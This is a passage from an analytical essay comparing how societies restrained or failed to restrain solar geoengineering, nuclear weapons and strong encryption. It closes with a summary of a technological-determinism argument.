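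Most construction is taking place under governments that never stopped building reactors. China had 37 of the 73 reactors under construction in mid-2026, by Green's count. Chinese and Russian companies were responsible for all but one of the 52 reactors started between 2020 and 2025. The United States, Britain and France led the 2023 pledge, but in *The state of nuclear power in 2026*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) could find only one final investment decision that had resulted from it by June. That decision was for two reactors at Sizewell in England, which will not produce electricity until the late 2030s at the earliest.

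## Solar geoengineering: cheap to do and not done

Solar panels and reactors limit global warming by replacing fossil fuels, which takes decades. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet directly by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. By some estimates, it would cost about a thousandth as much as the damage from warming by mid-century. No country has tried it, although almost no laws forbid it.

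### How stratospheric aerosol injection works

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines blew roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather. The world was about half a degree Celsius cooler the next year. Stratospheric aerosol injection, the most studied form of solar geoengineering, would imitate the volcano continuously:

1. Aircraft carry sulphur dioxide, or some other reflective material, to a height of about 20 kilometres.
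2. Over several weeks the gas turns into an aerosol, a haze of tiny droplets of sulphuric acid.
3. Winds spread the droplets around the globe, and they reflect a percent or so of the incoming sunlight.
4. The droplets sink out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the aircraft have to keep flying. Lower down, rain would wash them out within days.

Climate models and past eruptions both indicate that average temperatures could begin to fall within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection of essays on the politics of geoengineering. But the cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall. For some regions, some models project more rain and others project less.

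The carbon dioxide stays in the air and keeps building up. Suppose a programme holds the temperature steady for forty years while emissions continue. At the recent rate of warming, about a quarter of a degree per decade, it would be offsetting a full degree of warming. If the flights stopped for good, most of that degree would arrive within about ten years, four times as fast as the world is warming now. Critics call this termination shock. A short interruption would do much less harm because the droplets last long enough for another country to resume the flights.

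### The size of the temptation

AI Impacts' case study of geoengineering, published in March 2023, puts the direct cost at $1 to $10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1 to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. AI Impacts also asks who might act on these figures:

| Who might do it | What they would gain | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A broad group of countries | $1 to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Reaching an agreement |
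| One large country | Around $10 billion a year | Fear of unknown risks |
| A coastal city | Less flooding | Levees cost the same or less |
| A large oil company | Continued demand for oil | Public backlash and lost markets |

The direct cost of solar geoengineering is mainly the cost of flying material to a great height. At $1,500 a tonne, for example, delivering 5 million tonnes a year would cost $7.5 billion. The benefit is avoiding most of the damage that climate change would otherwise do. AI Impacts also counts up to $100 billion a year in indirect costs, because dimmer sunlight would reduce the output of solar panels and possibly of farms.

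The figure for a single country comes from a different method, based on what large countries already spend on climate policy and what they expect to gain from it. The two methods give inconsistent results. A country with a sixth of the world economy and an average share of the damage would avoid losses of at least $170 billion a year, not $10 billion. A later summary, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, says it is unclear whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The trillions in avoided losses are also decades away, while a government that acted now would be blamed immediately.

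Critics mostly accept that the flights would be cheap but dispute the benefits. The risks include damage to the ozone layer, shifts in rainfall and dependence on the technology. AI Impacts considers them much smaller than the risks of unchecked climate change. This may well be true for the world as a whole, but it would not help a farmer whose rains fail. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, said that deployment "would create winners and losers" (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). No one has set up a way to compensate the losers or even to identify them, which is hard because a drought might have happened anyway.

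Many critics also expect governments to cut emissions more slowly if they can cool the planet cheaply. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and ten extra years at that rate would add almost 0.2°C of warming. That warming would last for centuries, and someone would have to keep offsetting it. AI Impacts replies that countries do not set their climate policies rationally now, so nobody can predict how they would react. This is a fair reason to doubt the critics' prediction, and an equally good reason to doubt that countries would keep cutting emissions.

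### Restraint without much law

For a long time scientists held the technology back by not discussing it. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says geoengineering was "pretty taboo" because people thought it would deter efforts to cut emissions. Researchers published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, argued for studying it. By 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year.

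Most of those papers relied on computer models. According to AI Impacts, most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering in 2023, the UN's climate science panel did not recommend experiments, and government funders who followed its lead rarely paid for any. AI Impacts counts two attempts since 2010 to run outdoor experiments in the stratosphere, but neither experiment took place. In Britain, scientists planned to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up, but called off the test in 2012 after protests and a dispute over a patent.

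The better-known attempt was Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. In 2017 David Keith, Frank Keutsch and their colleagues announced a plan to send a balloon with propellers to an altitude of about 20 kilometres. It would release about a kilogram of powdered chalk, then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles clumped, reacted with the air and scattered light. A programme to cool the planet would need billions of times as much material.

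Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019. The team then planned a June 2021 flight from northern Sweden to test the balloon's equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in objecting that nobody had consulted them about a technology with such large risks. In March 2021 the committee advised the team to consult the Swedish public before flying, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard abandoned the project in March 2024.

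Opponents stopped SCoPEx without a ruling from any court or regulator. They could not plausibly say that a kilogram of chalk was dangerous, and their main objections concerned consent and where the research would lead. They succeeded because the team needed a launch site and its own committee's approval, and had promised to listen.

Opponents have had less success getting governments to adopt formal rules. In 2010 the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention asked countries to refrain from geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, but the request is not binding and exempts small experiments. In 2022 a group of academics launched the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which asks governments to stop funding the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and never deploy it. They argue that no fair system for controlling the world's temperature is possible under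 present politics. Hundreds of researchers signed, but governments have not made it a treaty. Countries have twice proposed resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly, and Lazard notes that neither passed.

### American state bans

Most existing geoengineering laws have other origins. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) attributes such bills largely to the "chemtrail" theory, the false belief that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals sprayed on purpose. Florida's law forbids releasing any substance in the state to change the weather, the climate or the intensity of sunlight. State officials call the law a success, although nobody was releasing substances for these purposes there.

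In the latest legislative session, politicians in 29 states introduced 70 such bills, and one became law. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has supported state bans, and a campaign called the GeoFight is using lawsuits, donations and social media to turn Republicans against the technology, according to *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026). State bans can stop local experiments, but they cannot keep out particles released elsewhere. Particles that an aircraft released over Texas or China would drift over Florida too.

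One local government in Alaska chose to require permits instead. In the summer of 2026, a company called Rainmaker surprised the town of Homer by testing cloud seeding, the spraying of particles into clouds to bring rain. On 20 October the Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has just under 60,000 residents, passed a law requiring anyone who wants to alter the weather or climate to disclose their plans and get permission, or pay a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls this a world first for climate interventions, though it builds on decades of similar rules in the American West. A fine will not deter a national government, but the law gives researchers a way to get consent, which the SCoPEx team never had.

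### What small experiments could settle

Supporters of research complain that the opposition is circular. People object to experiments because no one has shown that the technology is safe, but their objections are part of the reason no one has. Mark Symes, who directs the British government's research programme on climate cooling, adds that current policies would lead to at least 2.8°C of warming. He argues in *Exploring Climate Cooling* (2026) that without objective evidence, governments might one day deploy the technology with no meaningful public scrutiny.

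The complaint is justified for only some unknowns. A flight like SCoPEx could have shown how particles behave in thin, cold air, conditions that laboratories reproduce poorly, but not what would happen to the monsoon. Rainfall varies so much from year to year that scientists could detect a change only after years of noticeably cooling the planet, which would amount to deployment. Lazard adds that more research cannot remove some of the uncertainty about regional effects, because it comes from natural chaos in the climate.

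Opponents also fear that research will give people a stake in deployment. This has begun to happen, though private investors created the clearest example.

### ARIA and Stardust

Symes's programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme has given £56.8 million to 22 projects, including studies of ethics and of people who live near volcanoes. Five involve outdoor experiments, but ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* lists only one in the stratosphere. In that experiment, a solar-powered glider would carry up a container with a few milligrams of minerals such as limestone, expose them to the stratospheric air for hours or weeks, and bring them all back.

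Even this needs an independent environmental assessment, talks with local people, a review by an oversight committee and final approval from ARIA's chief executive. In April 2026 the team was still looking for a site. The other outdoor projects concern sea ice and clouds. A team in Arctic Canada has been pumping seawater onto ice since January 2026 to thicken it. British tests of sea spray to brighten clouds will not begin before 2028.

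Stardust, an Israeli-American company that physicists founded in 2023, has raised $75 million, about as much as ARIA's entire programme. It wants governments to pay it to make, disperse and monitor reflective particles, and has hired a Washington lobbying firm. In May 2026, after years of secrecy, it revealed that its particles are made of silica and calcium carbonate. Solid particles might heat the stratosphere less than sulphuric acid does, and the company hopes they will react less with the gases there.

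SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collected scientists' reactions. Keith, formerly of SCoPEx, liked some of the chemistry. But he thought Stardust's method of dispersing the powder was still a few orders of magnitude short of practical use, and that untried particles carry more unknown risks than sulphates. Ali Akherati, who models aerosols, pointed out that the company had measured reactions at room temperature. He said that sulphuric acid in the stratosphere would coat the particles and make them behave much like the droplets they are meant to replace. ARIA's glider could test part of this with a few milligrams, which is a good argument for allowing the flight.

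Stardust had planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles*. A jet would have drawn in stratospheric air and mixed it with particles on board. SRM360's *Stardust* reports that the company now has no plans for outdoor tests. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, is the only company known to be putting reflective material into the stratosphere. It releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits", but the amounts are far too small to affect the climate. After Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico in 2022, the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments.

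### Lasting restraint or a delay

AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology yet, since it works quickly and warming is not yet very costly. By the strict standard for restraint, governments have therefore given up little so far by not cooling the planet. Opponents have, however, held back research. SCoPEx might have released its chalk in the early 2020s, and as of late 2026 no comparable measurement is close, so the delay is about five years and growing.

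The taboo is weakening. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. The United Nations now accepts that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach, and some mainstream environmental groups openly call for research. Cynthia Scharf, a former UN official, told a workshop in September that defence, trade and agriculture ministries are taking an interest, mostly in private. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) reports that she worries populist leaders could seize on the technology in a crisis. At the same workshop, Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher, said that if President Trump wanted to reflect sunlight, deployment could begin within a week or so.

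No one could start solar geoengineering within a week, because no one has a fleet that can carry heavy loads to 20 kilometres. Building one would take years and would be hard to hide. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's similar conclusion that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature. A large country acting openly is a more serious possibility, and other governments have no agreed way to respond. ARIA paid for three two-day simulations in which 35 experts and officials played governments and other parties to a crisis over aerosol injection. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that none produced an agreement. Players exploited the vague line between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments.

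The restraint will probably prove temporary, at least for research. It has depended on scientists' disapproval and on campaigns against teams that cared about consent, and neither would do much to stop a government facing deadly heatwaves or failed harvests. Fear of blame might stop one, because if a country cooled the planet, every neighbour that then had a flood or a drought would blame it.

A government with a fleet ready could start the cooling within months, so it would lose little by waiting to deploy. It could lose much more by delaying the research, because it would not have time to study a new particle in an emergency. Sandro Vattioni, an atmospheric physicist at ETH Zurich, told SRM360 that scientists needed decades of international work to understand how the sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere affects ozone, and that a new particle would require a similar effort.

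## Nuclear weapons and strong encryption: restrictions that failed or half worked

Nuclear weapons and strong encryption were much more tempting than solar geoengineering has been so far, and efforts to restrict them worked less well. Nobody stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from building the bomb, although only nine countries have it today, far fewer than American officials feared in 1963. Strong encryption scrambles messages so well that intelligence agencies cannot read them. The US government spent about two decades trying to stop it from spreading abroad, but billions of people now have it on their phones.

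### The Baruch Plan

Some physicists tried to slow the development of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, who realised early that splitting uranium atoms might produce a weapon, urged his colleagues to keep their results secret. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study that found his success limited or ambiguous at best. The American project that followed was also secret, but Soviet spies infiltrated it.

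In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists proposed an international authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make a bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they relied less on inspections than on this ownership. It would have made cheating easier to spot, because any uranium plant the authority didn't run would have been a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have had to work out what the plant was for.

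President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first.

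At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

Baruch was a stubborn negotiator, and Time complained in *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* that he seemed to treat the slightest change as an outrage. Still, better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Documents from his files, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely and added a call for international inspection when the Americans attacked them for leaving it out. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested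 one in August 1949.

### The bargain of 1968

By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Research that Hatz reviews suggests that this shared interest, which did not exist in 1946, made a narrower agreement possible.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals, but requires them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

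The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Any member may leave on three months' notice.

### How the controls work

The basic design of a bomb has been public for decades, so control depends on limiting access to fissile material. That means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to make. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Typical reactor fuel is 4 percent uranium-235, and to make it a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms. To reach 90 percent, which suits a weapon, it needs to remove only about 167 more. A country that enriches its own reactor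 fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

Governments use several controls together:

- Inspections: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks each country's records against its stocks, seals containers and installs cameras. Its inspectors cannot stop a government from diverting material, but they can raise the alarm before it has a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme alongside the sites they visited, and the agency then sought wider access.
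- Export controls: in 1974 India tested a device made with supposedly peaceful facilities, and the main supplier countries began to coordinate limits on what they sold. The limits leaked. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.
- Security guarantees: the United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan, South Korea and other allies, which gave them less reason to build weapons of their own.
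- Test bans: a 1963 treaty prohibits nuclear tests except underground, where they cost more and are harder to carry out.

### Forecasts and results

In *The President's News Conference* (1963), President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of a world full of nuclear powers "unless we are successful" in negotiating a test ban. The table compares the numbers he gave with what happened. It counts Israel, which has never admitted having nuclear weapons but probably had them by 1967.

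| Year | Nuclear powers Kennedy feared | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | – | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 to 20 | 6, or 7 with India |
| 2026 | – | 9 |

Kennedy's fears drew on a secret memorandum from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Lavoy (2004) recounts in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* that McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which he had not listed.

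The comparison makes restraint look more effective than it was. McNamara thought Canada could test a bomb within one or two years, but he rated its motivation as very low and Italy's as low. Kennedy's highest figures make sense only as a count of countries that could build the bomb, many of which had little wish to.

American intelligence agencies did better in 1966, when they also considered countries' motives. They expected only India to start a weapons programme in the next several years, and thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the most likely to want weapons within a decade. All of these countries except Egypt eventually got the bomb. But the agencies missed that India had already been working on a bomb in secret for years, and they overestimated how much foreign help South Africa would need.

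### Countries that turned back

Some countries did want nuclear weapons, or already had them, and gave them up:

| Country | What it had | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A research programme | The government dropped it in the 1960s and signed the NPT |
| Egypt | An ambition, and requests to Moscow and Beijing for weapons | Both refused, and Egypt gave up after losing the 1967 war |
| South Korea | A secret programme in the 1970s | The United States threatened to withdraw its support |
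| Taiwan | Secret work in the 1970s and 1980s | The United States forced it to stop |
| Argentina and Brazil | Rival enrichment programmes | Civilian governments agreed to inspect each other |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | The government ended the programme in 1989 and dismantled them |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet warheads left on their soil in 1991 | They sent them to Russia by 1996 |
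| Libya | Imported centrifuge parts | It gave them up in 2003 to end its isolation |

If all eleven had completed their programmes and kept the weapons, there would now be twenty nuclear-armed states, close to the number Kennedy feared, although decades later. But several of these states were years away from a bomb and might have failed or lost interest anyway. The three former Soviet republics are an unusual case, because Moscow controlled the codes for the weapons on their soil.

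Later events have made such decisions harder to recommend. Ukraine received assurances in 1994 that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders, and Russia invaded twenty years later. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in 2011 in an uprising backed by NATO aircraft.

### Could anyone have stopped the bomb?

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control a technology, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and conclude that humanity failed it. They are right about the countries that wanted the bomb most. Neither Szilard's secrecy nor Baruch's plan prevented the arms race, and none of the five powers recognised by the NPT has disarmed. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb despite foreign opposition.

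But their view does not explain why so few countries followed. Vermeer (2024) writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that dozens of countries could have acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten have built them. If a large military advantage were enough to make a technology spread, Germany, Japan and Canada would have had arsenals by the 1970s.

It is harder to say how much of this restraint is due to the treaty and the controls. Lavoy credits American policy under President Johnson with slowing the spread considerably. The 1985 US intelligence assessment that he describes gave more weight to motives. It found that governments had been less eager for the bomb than analysts once thought, and that the disadvantages of trying to get one had grown while the expected gains had fallen. Many countries that signed the NPT had no plans for a bomb, so their restraint since then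 proves little about the treaty's effect.

South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that pressure worked. Both had dangerous neighbours and had started secret nuclear weapons programmes, but they relied too heavily on American protection to risk losing it. A guarantee from a nuclear power partly substitutes for an ally having its own bomb. Outside pressure had much less effect on countries that had no such protector, or whose protector had other priorities. The controls therefore probably stopped several more countries from becoming nuclear powers, but they did nothing to end the danger from countries that already had the weapons.

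### The treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range weapons (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension. In September he called for talks with both Russia and China, and the Kremlin said talks with Washington were long overdue (The News International, 2026, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*). China had said in the spring that it had no interest in such talks.

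The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). That is down from a peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s. SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. In March, France's president also ordered an increase.

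The NPT is also in trouble. Its members meet every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the largest dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on criticising Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which IAEA inspectors had been monitoring.

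In the 1960s American officials considered bombing China's nuclear facilities, including jointly with the Soviet Union, but decided against it. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs very little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

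In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss renewed inspections while under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). That month the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of the country's NPT membership, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). Members of parliament had registered bills to withdraw from the treaty, but none had passed by 23 November, the Russian magazine Profil (2026) reported. If Iran leaves, other governments in the region will have to plan without knowing what it is doing with its uranium.

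### Why the United States treated encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments used it. The Allies had read German and Japanese military messages in the Second World War, so American officials saw good codes as military equipment. The United States put encryption on its list of munitions, alongside tanks and missiles, and required a licence to export it.

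Computers then gave banks and other businesses a reason to want encryption, and in 1976 American academics published the idea of public-key cryptography. Previously, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. With the new method, anyone could scramble a message with a key the recipient had published, but only the recipient's private key could unscramble it, so strangers could communicate securely over an open network. British government mathematicians had made the same discovery a few years earlier but kept it secret until 1997, when the academic version was already in use around the world.

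The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared losing the ability to read them. Vermeer recounts that it tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. It also warned an engineers' association that a conference on the subject would break the arms export rules. When the press found out, Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA changed its approach and began talking to universities, which accepted that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research. Vermeer credits the early success of the controls to this agreement, which broke down as commercial demand grew and companies felt shut out of decisions.

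For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10²² years. Because of the export rule, browser makers produced a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else.

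### The Clipper Chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, in which people would get strong encryption and the government would keep a way in. The NSA designed a chip for telephones, known as the Clipper Chip, that worked as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave every chip its own permanent key. Two government agencies each stored half of it.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh key and used it to scramble the conversation.
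3. The chip also sent a short block of data containing the call's key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
4. Police with legal authority to listen could obtain both halves of the permanent key, unlock the block and decode the call.

The receiving chip worked only if the block passed a check, which was meant to stop users from removing the block. But the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, showed that a user could find a false block that passed in well under an hour and then talk securely without leaving the police a usable key.

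The scheme's larger problems were that the chip was voluntary, so criminals could buy something else, and that foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose encryption keys the US government held. Few people bought one, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years.

### Phil Zimmermann and the courts

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Someone posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal investigators spent three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. This case, the most famous of its kind, does not fit the statement by Barnett and colleagues that the United States prosecuted developers.

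Under the export rules, the State Department in 1994 let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption programs but refused to let him export a disk with the same programs. PGP's supporters took advantage of this distinction by printing its code in books and shipping them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects code. Karn had lost his own case in a lower court, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

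President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 his administration let companies sell products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review, and it lifted almost all export controls on publicly available code.

### What the export rules achieved

The NSA was trying to contain encryption programs such as PGP, which were only text. A programmer could copy PGP at no cost and send it abroad in minutes, and anyone who had it needed no further supplies. Foreign companies could also write their own programs, and a 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American banks, hospitals and online shops needed encryption to do business over the internet, and American software companies were losing foreign customers to rivals that faced no export limits. In 1996 a report from the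 US National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

Vermeer considers it very likely that the controls limited the spread of strong encryption worldwide, but motivated users could still get it. The controls had the most effect on large companies that obeyed the law, and therefore on their ordinary customers, and the least effect on the spies and criminals who most worried the NSA.

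The export restrictions also did lasting damage. Engineers had built the weak export keys into common standards, and many systems still accepted them long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick browsers and websites into using these weak keys. Americans were vulnerable too, although the policy was meant to protect them.

### New demands for access

Governments are still trying to read encrypted messages. In 2018 Australia passed a law that lets officials order companies to help them access encrypted data, as long as this does not create a "systemic weakness". In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting regulators order messaging services to scan for images of child abuse, which would mean checking private messages before they are encrypted. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their version of the proposal.

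Britain went further in January 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers had stored with the company's strongest encryption. Apple instead stopped offering that encryption in Britain. American officials objected to the order, and in August their intelligence chief said Britain had backed down. But within weeks newspapers reported a new order, limited to British users.

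Police officers argue that end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company carrying a message from reading it, lets child abusers and terrorists hide from lawful searches. The harm is real, and a company that uses it cannot obey a warrant for the messages. Most security experts reply that nobody knows how to build a way in that only honest officials can use. A strong example came in 2024, when Chinese hackers broke into American telephone companies and reached systems built for police wiretaps. American officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

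The British order shows how governments' position has changed since the 1990s. Nobody could recall the copies of PGP, but most people now get encryption from a few large companies such as Apple and Meta, which a government can threaten with fines or the loss of a market. Governments can therefore influence the encryption ordinary users get, though a determined criminal can still install free software from somewhere else.

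### Materials, copies and customers

Knowledge leaked in both cases, but it was far more useful to people who wanted encryption. Someone who downloaded PGP in 1991 could use strong encryption the same day. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons program in 2003. Enrichment required precise machinery, special metals and years of practice, all of which foreign agencies could watch for.

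Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery, which began in the eighteenth century and lasted until 1843, fall in between. The machines were bulky, but any competent workshop could build one from a good description. Samuel Slater memorised the design of a cotton-spinning mill, sailed to America in 1789 and soon had one running in Rhode Island.

The two technologies also differed in who wanted them. Only governments, of which there were fewer than two hundred, had a serious use for nuclear weapons, and most decided they were safer without them. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a few suspects. Millions of people and businesses wanted encryption, mostly for harmless reasons, and American companies lobbied Congress for the right to sell it to them.

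## What separates the technologies that were steered from those that were not

Inspectors could watch uranium plants but not software, which helps explain why controls worked better on nuclear weapons than on encryption. This difference doesn't explain why Germany closed working reactors, or why there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child. The tables below compare all six technologies, starting with what each one offered and how hard it was to make.

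| Technology | Gain for a user | Close substitute | Who could make it | Chokepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small for most people, with a high risk of failure | None for a cloned child; reprogrammed cells for research cloning | A few laboratories, since 2013 at the earliest | Human eggs and rare skills |
| Solar panels | A loss without subsidy for decades, except off the grid | Coal, gas and nuclear power | Manufacturers in any industrial country | None that lasted |
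| Nuclear power | Moderate, after years of construction | Coal and gas | A few suppliers, which sell to many countries | Fuel, sites and licences |
| Solar geoengineering | Large for the world by mid-century, unclear for one country | None that works as fast | Large countries, once they had the aircraft | Aircraft that can carry heavy loads to 20 kilometres |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large for a threatened government | An ally's protection, for some countries | Dozens of countries, after years of work | Enriched uranium and plutonium |
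| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | None | Any good programmer | None in the 1990s; a few large companies now |

The people involved differed just as much:

| Technology | Who bore the harm, or would have | Organised groups for and against | Was the choice reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Cloned children and the women who carried them | Almost nobody for cloned children; nearly every government against | No |
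| Solar panels | Customers who paid for the subsidies | Manufacturers, panel owners and Chinese local officials for; fossil fuel companies against | Partly: Spain, China and the United States cut support |
| Nuclear power | People near an accident; after closures, people who breathed coal smoke | Manufacturers and power companies for; local protesters and Green parties against | Yes, in several countries |
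| Solar geoengineering | Regions that lost rainfall | Some researchers and a few start-ups for; environmental groups and the Saami Council against | Not yet, though the taboo is weakening |
| Nuclear weapons | Anyone within range | Governments that felt threatened for; the superpowers against any further spread | In a few countries, such as South Africa |
| Strong encryption | Victims of crimes that police could not investigate | Software companies and banks for; intelligence agencies and police against | Yes, by 2000, though governments are demanding access again |

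Some of these entries are rough judgements. Governments came closest to getting what they wanted with cloning and solar panels, partly succeeded with nuclear weapons, and succeeded least with encryption. The restraint on geoengineering came mostly from scientists and campaigners.

### The determinist argument, premise by premise

Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, think choices like these make little difference. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument goes roughly like this:

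1. Each technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier ones exist, invention follows quickly, and often several people get there at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, and both had irrigation, street grids and tax officials.
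4. Most problems therefore have only one efficient solution, and societies cannot choose a different one for long.
5. The apparent exceptions prove little. Nuclear power had substitutes, and cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage.
6. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, people may manage to delay or regulate it, but they cannot forgo it.

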